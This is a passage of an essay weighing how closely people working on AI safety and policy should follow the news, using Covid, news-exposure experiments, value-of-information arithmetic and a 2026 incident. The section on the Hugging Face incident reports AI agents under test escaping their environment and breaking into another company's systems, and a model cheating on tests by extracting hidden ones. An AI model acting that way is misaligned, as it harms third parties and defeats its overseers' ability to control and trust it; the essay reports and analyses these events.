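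Linch, another EA Forum member, replied that she had chosen the evidence that suited her. He pointed to a forecaster's warning on 24 January, an EA Forum post on the 26th and a comment of his own on the 27th. There had been one alarmed article in the New York Times, but also many calmer reports and bad forecasts that February. He agreed that the rationalists had been slower than some groups, perhaps including the general public in Taiwan, but didn't find it credible that they had been slower than officials or the public in America and Europe.

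Bouchard answered that anyone can find a few worried people in a large group, and that shoppers were buying up masks on the same dates. Linch said this could apply to her article too, but found the polls much stronger than her other evidence. She also accepted that people in the American poll had reported surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, though not as high as for Covid. If many people say they're very concerned about every outbreak, their concern is weak evidence that they had recognised this one.

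By the end they disagreed less. Bouchard said that she wasn't claiming LessWrong had clearly been behind, and that any delay was a week at most.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "early". The EA Forum post of 26 January said it was reasonable to give more than a 2% chance to a disaster that killed over 50 million people within a year. Even a 2% chance of 50 million deaths means a million expected deaths, which is plenty of reason to prepare. But someone who says 2% has not predicted a pandemic. One commenter said the real claim was that rationalists took a small chance of an enormous disaster seriously and acted on it. He mentioned a member who had made 700% by betting that Covid would be a big deal, though that member had spoken up after the New York Times article.

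Another commenter thought that by 28 February the danger was obvious to anyone who looked, but that most people in the English-speaking world hadn't looked. On this view, LessWrong deserves credit for doing better than the general public, even if it did no better than many virologists and people who prepare for disasters as a hobby. The credit is for reasoning well about facts already in the news, more than for speed.

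In April 2020, Gregory Lewis, who researches biological risks and belongs to the effective altruism movement, harshly criticised the movement's initial response to COVID-19, including its standards of reasoning. People who guessed correctly about the pandemic in January could still judge it poorly in March.

A better test would choose its measure in advance, such as the date when someone first gave a pandemic at least a 10% chance or first changed their plans because of it. Researchers could compare LessWrong users with computer science students who had never visited the site, a comparison group Bouchard suggests. Without a comparison group, the Covid case is weak evidence that the community will notice the next danger for itself.

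### Whether outsiders stop listening

Covid also provides the best evidence on whether a group loses standing by being late. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, credited the rationality community with convincing him that Britain needed to change its Covid policy, so he evidently thought its members were worth reading.

Bouchard doubts his account of events. Scientists were still publicly demanding stricter measures on 14 March, more than two weeks after the LessWrong warning, and the government didn't announce a national lockdown until the 23rd. Another commenter argued more generally that rationalists could persuade Cummings because he read them. He probably didn't read the forums where others were giving the same warning. If so, a group's influence depends less on being early than on being read by decision-makers.

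Members have also been useful without being first. In August 2020 some of them launched microCOVID, a website for estimating the risk of catching the virus from different activities. A similar calculator had come out in May, but one member used microCOVID to convince his father that meeting people outdoors was very low-risk.

None of these cases shows officials dismissing the community because it was behind on the news, but such a dismissal is easy to imagine. A researcher who tells a legislator's staff that the AI Safety Institute has closed will look foolish if the staff spoke to its director last week. This makes utilistrutil's claim about lost expertise plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the claim about outdated beliefs.

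### What happens when people get more or less news

Cases can't show how much following the news helps, because people who follow it differ in many other ways from people who don't. Economists and political scientists have dealt with this problem by randomly assigning people to get more or less news.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. Of these, 61% were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks for less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to do it. Among those who left, scores on factual questions about recent news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. Their political views also became less polarised and they felt somewhat happier, so both sides of the dispute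 can cite the study.

Many of the same researchers worked on a much larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users, before the 2020 election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall knowledge. Further analysis suggested that people who left knew less about general news but possibly also believed less misinformation, and these two changes could cancel out in a single knowledge score.

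In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025), Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications on. Some followed news accounts, and the others followed accounts about subjects such as cooking or cinema. The news group learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news more.

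This experiment is good evidence against the idea that following the news generally leaves people worse informed, and it is about as close as any experiment has come to testing a daily skim of the headlines. But the participants were ordinary social media users, many of whom may have seen little news beforehand, so a LessWrong member who already reads Zvi would probably gain less. Most arguments about AI also depend on judging what will happen next, which is harder than knowing what has happened.

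### Forecasters with and without current news

AI forecasters allow a cleaner comparison, since a language model has almost no information about events after its training data ends. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for recent news articles, summarised them and gave a probability. They tested it on forecasting-site questions that opened after the model's training data ended.

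Their Brier scores are on half the scale of the forecasting tournament's, so someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The best model without search scored 0.208, the full system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149. The news probably accounts for much of the system's improvement, but perhaps not all, because the researchers also trained the system on good examples of forecasting and averaged several of its answers. Even with the articles, the system did worse than the crowd, so access to news doesn't replace judgement.

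The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts about future progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On one coding test, the median expert forecast a score of 14%, but AI systems reached 33%.

The experts' forecast alone doesn't show whether they had kept up with the news, because they could have reached it for different reasons. Suppose the best score was 10% when they answered. An expert who knew this and expected the score to rise by two-fifths would say 14%. So would an expert who thought the best score was still 4% and expected it to reach three and a half times that. Only the second expert needed more news, while the first needed a better idea of how quickly such scores rise and might have got it from a chart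 of older tests.

The result that proved the experts wrong also came after their forecasts, so they couldn't have read about it beforehand. They may have misjudged how hard developers would work on that test. Forecasts that were much too low on one test also don't show how far off the experts were on the others.

The institute could tell these explanations apart with little extra work. It could ask each expert to estimate the current best score before making a forecast, and see whether those who get it wrong also make worse forecasts. It could then give a randomly chosen half of the panel a one-page summary of the latest results. If that half's forecasts were much more accurate, lack of news would be a large part of the problem. If both halves were equally inaccurate, the experts would probably do better to study how quickly AI systems had mastered past tests.

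## When news changes a decision, and how closely to follow it

Someone can follow the news, make better forecasts because of it, and still do exactly what they would have done anyway. Economists measure the practical benefit with the value of information, the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before:

value of information = expected result of choosing after learning − expected result of choosing now

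Suppose a policy researcher has to choose between a long study and a short briefing as a project for the next year. The study would be worth 10 if Congress is still open to passing an AI law when the study comes out, and 0 if not. The briefing would be worth 6 either way. The researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that Congress will no longer be open to a law by then, so the study has an expected value of 70% × 10, or 7, and is the better choice.

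Suppose the researcher could find out for certain in advance whether the window will stay open. In 70% of cases it will, and they would write the study, worth 10. In the other 30% they would write the briefing, worth 6. The average is 8.8, so knowing in advance is worth 8.8 − 7, or 1.8.

Most news is much less decisive. If q is the chance of closure, the study is worth 10 × (1 − q), which is more than the briefing's 6 until q reaches 40%. A report that moves the researcher's estimate from 30% to either 25% or 35% has no value for this decision, however accurate it is, because they will write the study in both cases. A stronger report might move the estimate to 20% or 50%. Conservation of expected evidence requires the possible estimates to average 30%, so the fall to 20% must be twice as likely as the rise to 50%. Two thirds of the time, the researcher writes the study, which is then worth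 8, and the rest of the time they switch to the briefing, worth 6. The average is 7.33, a gain of 0.33 over the 7 they would expect without the report.

Several weak reports can together matter as much as one strong report. If five in a row each add three percentage points to the chance of closure, the researcher ends at 45% and should switch, whether they read the reports daily or all at once.

Time spent reading can go on the same scale, as the value of the work it replaces. If the study takes 2,000 hours and is worth 7, an hour of work is worth 0.0035. Five minutes of headlines a day take about 30 hours a year and replace work worth 0.11, while an hour a day replaces work worth 1.28. In a year whose news amounted to one report worth 0.33, the five minutes would be worthwhile and the hour wouldn't. This assumes that reading always replaces work, which overstates the loss for people who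 skim the headlines on the bus.

Information also loses value as a project goes on. If the researcher learns of the closure halfway through the year and has time to get only half the benefit of the briefing, knowing about it for certain is worth 0.9 instead of 1.8.

### How much different kinds of work depend on events

The EA Forum commenter's suggestion to ask how sensitive one's work is to developments is a rough version of this calculation. A person can work out the threshold at which they would change plans, like the 40% in the example, and then ask how likely the coming year's news is to move them to it.

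News is very unlikely to change most theorists' decisions. They might change course if it became clear that dangerous AI will work quite differently from the systems their theory describes. But evidence about that builds up over years, so reviewing it once a year is probably enough.

Empirical safety research depends on which models exist and whether researchers can use them. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. A team halfway through its experiments on Fable 5 would have had to wait or start again on another model. The team would have learned of the suspension as soon as the model stopped responding, so following the news would have helped only if it gave them enough notice to finish first.

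People in policy have the most to gain, though it depends on how long their projects take. Four reports from September 2026 concern the chances of an American AI law:

- On the 14th, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws.
- On the 15th, two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
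- On the 16th, the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", in the words of Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, although a few senators were still trying.
- On the 29th, the same two reporters wrote that talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Someone with a one-page amendment ready had about two weeks to send it, and could easily have missed the chance by checking the news once a month. A researcher starting a year-long study had no reason to react to any of the four reports, because the study was never going to come out before November. The election mattered far more to that researcher. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that many voters had AI on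 their minds. If the researcher had abandoned the study after reading in September that the window was closing, they would have mistaken the window before the election for the one after it.

How closely advocates should follow the news depends on whom they are trying to persuade. A volunteer who asks people to phone their representatives can do so in any month. Deciding which party to build relationships with is harder, because the choice may depend on when transformative AI arrives. One EA Forum member thought advocates should concentrate more on Republicans the more likely it is to arrive before January 2029, when the next president takes office. Democrats would have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

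Career choices have high stakes but come up rarely, so a few days of careful reading before each one is better than following the news daily. On the EA Forum, one writer on AI careers said that expected dates for advanced AI moved so much between 2022 and 2024 that many effective altruists should reconsider their plans, though he agreed that they shouldn't adjust them from month to month. He also thought that investing in skills or organisations can give a person about ten times as much influence later. If so, the investment is worthwhile as long as the chance of finishing in time is above one in ten. Someone who lowers their estimate of that chance from 60% to 40% after a run of impressive models should still invest.

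Dahlgren's exception for people who work full-time on AI safety only roughly matches who needs the news. A theorist works full-time and needs little news, while a student choosing between a PhD and a job in government may need quite a lot of it for a month. It's still a decent rule for people who don't want to do any calculations, since most people outside the field have few decisions that depend on the latest developments. For those who only want the big picture, Dahlgren recommends an introduction by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which takes about an hour to read.

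### Plans that work whatever the forecast

The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US made the strongest version of this argument on the EA Forum in 2025. She thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had been clearly too high for at least two years, so it was time to work on solutions. She argued that most changes in timelines won't affect a good plan, and that people who have to change strategy with every new model had too fragile a plan from the start and should find one that allows for more powerful models in advance.

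She had seen people drop projects that might have reached their full effect in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. They had treated their median forecast for AI's arrival as a deadline after which nothing would count. A project usually does some good along the way. If it does 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of good in its first four years, it will have done 6 even if AI makes the fourth year irrelevant. There is also a good chance that AI will arrive later than the median forecast. She thought these people would have been better off knowing roughly 90% less of the discussion of timelines.

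Several commenters agreed at least in part. One said that if 90% of people will be unemployed, or humanity is at risk of extinction, the same policies are needed whether that is five or seven years away. Another thought "what AI came out today" gets too much attention, but blamed an obsession with recent news more than an interest in timelines.

Others said that dates do affect some decisions. They asked whether the current American administration or the next one will make the most important choices about AI, whether donors should spend their money now or save it, and whether the people in charge will remember anything campaigners said in 2025. One commenter thought that even a campaign for a pause depends on timing, because campaigners need to know whether frightening incidents will come before AI has taken power away from the public.

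The policy researcher's example shows a gap in the leader's argument. The short briefing is the robust plan, since it is worth 6 whatever Congress does. But the fragile study is worth 7 on average, so the researcher would do worse on average by rejecting it for being fragile. News would still matter if the researcher chose the briefing, because learning for certain that the window will stay open would be a good reason to switch to the study. News has no value for a plan only if the plan remains better than the alternatives whatever the news is.

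She believes that a campaign for a pause passes this test. A commenter raised an objection from the researcher Carl Shulman, who worries that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. She replied that trying to time it is too clever, because campaigning builds influence rather than using it up. If she is right, PauseAI should do much the same thing every month and can ignore most of the news. If Shulman is right, recognising when to push would be very valuable. Their disagreement is about how political influence works, and reading more AI news is unlikely to settle it.

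### Dramatic events and coordination

Scott Alexander thinks dramatic events should rarely change anyone's beliefs much, but he makes a large exception for how they help people coordinate. His example is the exposure of the film producer Harvey Weinstein. In Alexander's account, people inside Hollywood already knew there was a lot of abuse, and many knew about Weinstein, so the reports taught them little. But each of them could now see that the others also knew and were angry enough to act. The abuse had become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it, knew that everyone else knew, and so on.

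Suppose an employee of an AI company would like to sign a public letter calling for limits on AI. Signing is worth 2 to them if many colleagues also sign, and −1 if hardly anyone does. If p is the chance that many will sign, the expected value of signing is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so they should sign only if p is above one third. News reports of an alarming incident might raise p from 20% to 50%, even if the employee learns nothing new about AI from them, because the employee knows that colleagues have seen the same reports. If the employee had heard about the incident privately, p would have stayed at 20%.

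News of this kind is valuable partly because other people have heard it too, a benefit that is missed when the value of information is calculated for a lone researcher. But this shared attention gives most people little reason to read the news daily, since they will hear about a widely discussed event anyway. It is a better reason to have a proposal ready in advance. Alexander advises activists to use such moments, but not to care about a danger only in the weeks after a disaster.

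### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to escape their test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and code.

The first dates below come from *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) and *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

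| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models did it and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models in stages |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish a letter |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
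| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

A daily reader could have known on 16 July that someone had broken into Hugging Face, but not that AI agents from a frontier developer were responsible. Anyone who kept private work on the site had good reason to check it that day. For nearly everyone else, the important fact was the agents' role, which became public on the 21st. A weekly digest would have included it by the time the letter appeared.

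*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. One policy expert who had talked to many of its signers told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

The letter fits Alexander's argument well. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. According to a count in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Those shares are small, but the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. An employee who had worried about being alone could now see that more than a thousand people had signed.

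It's less clear how much the incident contributed to the letter, which doesn't mention Hugging Face and is mainly about AI systems that do AI research. Metz and Ghaffary point out in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down. The incident may have brought the letter more signatures and attention without being the reason for it.

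OpenAI's Sam Altman, who didn't sign, called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). He said that OpenAI had paused its testing while it better isolated its test environments, and that the industry might have to slow down at some point.

#### Whether the news changed anyone's advice

Zvi provides a useful test because he wrote down both what he would have recommended before the incident and what he recommended after it. Before the incident, he would have opposed forcing all developers to slow down, because it was too soon and the tools for doing so were poor. He would have supported preparing those tools, moving resources into safety work, and requiring any developer that couldn't pass safety tests to pause until it could. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix severe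 problems with its models, and that its rivals should check whether they needed to do the same. He also thought preparing for a coordinated slowdown had become more urgent.

So the incident changed Zvi's advice about one company and left most of the rest in place. That change followed from a rule he says he already held, that developers who fail should pause. This is roughly how Alexander thinks a prepared person should react. However, Zvi wrote the "before" list after the incident, so hindsight may have improved it.

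One LessWrong commenter said he barely reacted to the incident because it was so easy to predict. A month earlier, in June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, cheated on tests at the highest rate METR had ever measured. The model had even extracted hidden tests, which the commenter called "the incident in miniature". Someone who read that report when it came out knew more about the danger than someone who read every headline until the middle of July, which is a good reason to read evaluations before headlines.

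It's still only one case, and he picked it out afterwards. He admitted he hadn't made a prediction and credited another member who had. Evaluations contain many worrying findings, and someone who expected a break-in after each one would often be wrong.

Not everyone found the attack predictable. An investigator who worked on the 26 August report by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change policy or opinion. The investigator and the commenter may both have been reasonable. METR's finding in June gave good grounds to expect a model to cheat, but much weaker grounds to expect a large group of agents to cooperate in a break-in.

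OpenAI's view of the incident also changed as more came out. At first it saw mainly a security problem, but it later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). Commentary went out of date even faster. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander remarked that the employees' letter had already made a part he wrote the day before obsolete. Readers who waited for the August reports missed six weeks of argument but got a much better account.

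#### Who made use of it

An alarming event can bring together people with very different aims. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the members were frustrated that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. They thought the incident showed the need for more open technology, which many people who want to slow AI down would consider dangerous.

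Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agents". They argue that OpenAI's managers set the goals and the safeguards, ignored the first warning signs on 26 May, and took about nine weeks to stop everything. They think investigators who ask why the models misbehaved are helping the company avoid blame.

The LessWrong commenter who had found the incident predictable was more worried that people would miss its meaning. He thought a warning shot helps only if somebody has already explained the larger danger, since otherwise governments will regulate hacking and ignore the risk of losing control of AI. He was emailing journalists one by one, and said that in France a ban on social media for under-15s had drawn attention away from the story. A year earlier, the leader of PauseAI US had similarly said that such events will help her cause mainly if people have already heard of a pause.

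The best reason to follow the news daily is to influence how the public understands an event, which requires knowing about it within days. Press officers, campaigners and a few researchers whom journalists call do this work, but most forum members do not.

#### What governments have done since

By 3 November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, as Nguyen and colleagues reported. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, largely about internal and external safety auditors. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), several bills were circulating in early December, with proposals for independent evaluation of models, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Lawmakers hadn't agreed which of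 these to pass, or whether a federal law should override state ones.

Two smaller steps address such incidents more directly. A bipartisan group of House members launched a caucus in November that will investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau and colleagues).

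Public opinion may have helped. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, which people can dislike without worrying about rogue AI, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres.

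Nearly five months after the incident, it had contributed to inquiries, a caucus and a good deal of drafting, but no federal law. This somewhat supports Alexander's view that dramatic events help people coordinate. It also suggests that people have months to act after a warning shot, at least on legislation. Someone who heard about this one a week late could still have taken part in nearly all of the response.

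### Ways of keeping up

Forum members report very different habits. One LessWrong member, who writes an AI newsletter, spends several hours a day keeping up and recommends this only to people "doing something silly" like writing a newsletter. Another spends about 45 minutes a day on Twitter, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks a year. A third, who hopes to help AI safety professionals keep up, checks a couple of sources most afternoons or evenings and blocks most of them in the morning. He saves longer pieces for later and reads about a fifth of them.

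The table compares five habits. The times for the digest, trackers and written predictions are guesses at what a moderate user would need.

| Habit | Hours a year | Objection it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 5 minutes a day | 30 | News arrives too late | Makes weak evidence look important |
| Weekly digest, 45 minutes | 39 | Daily news is mostly noise | Relies on the writer's judgement |
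| Trackers and evaluations, an hour a month | 12 | News selects the unusual and the exaggerated | Misses politics |
| Written predictions, two hours a quarter | 8 | Readers become overconfident | Misses what nobody foresaw |
| Someone else's daily summary, 10–20 minutes | 61–122 | There is too much to read | Comes with someone else's point of view |

#### Headlines and digests

Daily headlines are better than a weekly digest only when a few days matter, and for the policy researcher they hardly do. If the benefit of the short briefing builds up evenly over the year, hearing about the closure a week late loses 6/52. With a 30% chance of a closure, the expected loss is 0.035, or about ten hours of work. A digest reader hears half a week late on average and so loses about five hours a year. Reading headlines for five minutes a day takes longer than that, so they aren't worth adding to the digest.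 They would be worth adding for someone who has only days to act, such as the person with an amendment to send.

A digest also lets some of the week's noise cancel out before anyone reads it. But a long digest can take more time to read than the headlines. By one member's count, Zvi published about 97,000 words in the first half of April 2026, which would take about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

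The member who checks his sources in the afternoon thinks he very rarely misses a big story, though each week he misses several smaller things he would have liked to know. About once a week he finds something on Twitter that he is very glad to have seen. He has also noticed that people in AI safety, including leaders of the field, sometimes learn about important facts, papers and organisations months or years later than they would have liked. These delays are much longer than the ones utilistrutil complains about. These people can hardly have missed months of headlines, so they would probably gain more from a better way of finding papers than from reading the news every day.

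#### Trackers and evaluations

Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving can look at METR's chart of time horizons or data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Both include ordinary results as well as spectacular ones, so they largely avoid the problem of selection. They also show a trend that a reader would otherwise have to piece together from dozens of announcements.

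Trackers are only as reliable as the tests they use, and METR's tests have become unreliable for the best models. Trackers also don't cover events such as an ultimatum from the Pentagon or a stalled bill. Full evaluation reports take longer to read, but they describe how a model behaves, and METR's readers could have known from them about the cheating in June.

#### Written predictions

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a LessWrong post from October 2023, lists what its writer expected by the end of 2024 and how much it should matter if each expectation proved wrong. The writer gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt formal policies for handling more dangerous models, and considered a failure to do so a moderate reason to worry more. The writer also expected Google's upcoming Gemini model to perform within ten percentage points of GPT-4 on average, and considered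 a bigger gap in either direction only slight evidence about timelines.

The most useful entry for a busy reader is about the 2024 American election. The writer put the chance of significant interference using AI at 65%, but thought it should hardly affect their beliefs unless it led to new policies or research. Everyone already knew such interference was possible. The writer could therefore skip months of stories about fake videos of candidates.

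Writing predictions down answers the complaint that people feel they had expected everything all along, but the writer acknowledged two problems with it. Some of the predictions were too vague to check, such as a 70% chance of "major moves" by the US government. Also, someone who commits in advance to ignoring a kind of event may ignore it even when it happens in a way they hadn't imagined.

A comment, rather than an event, changed the writer's mind soonest. The commenter cited a paper arguing that language models would not remove the main obstacles to biological attacks. The writer became much less certain that such models add to the danger, and called the comment one of the most valuable things they had read in two weeks.

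#### Delegation

The communications team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, runs a small newsroom called AI StopWatch. Its staff publish two to five posts a day and a daily podcast of 10 to 20 minutes. Over six months, Howe and his colleagues there added about 3,400 articles, videos and other items to a database, or nearly 19 a day, which few people with another job could do.

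The newsroom's slogan is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", so listeners know where its writers stand. That is better than a hidden bias, but people who hear only this podcast will still get more stories that fit the writers' view. Howe says LessWrong readers aren't the podcast's main audience, since they usually have sources they trust. He had in mind people like his mother or his representative in Congress.

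A research group could delegate on a smaller scale. If ten colleagues take turns following the news for a week, each is on duty about five weeks a year. At half an hour a day, that takes each person around 18 hours a year, or less than five minutes a day on average. Each colleague should first write down what would change their plans, so that whoever is on duty knows what to report. The policy researcher, for example, might ask to be told if the chance of an AI law next year seems to have fallen below 60%.
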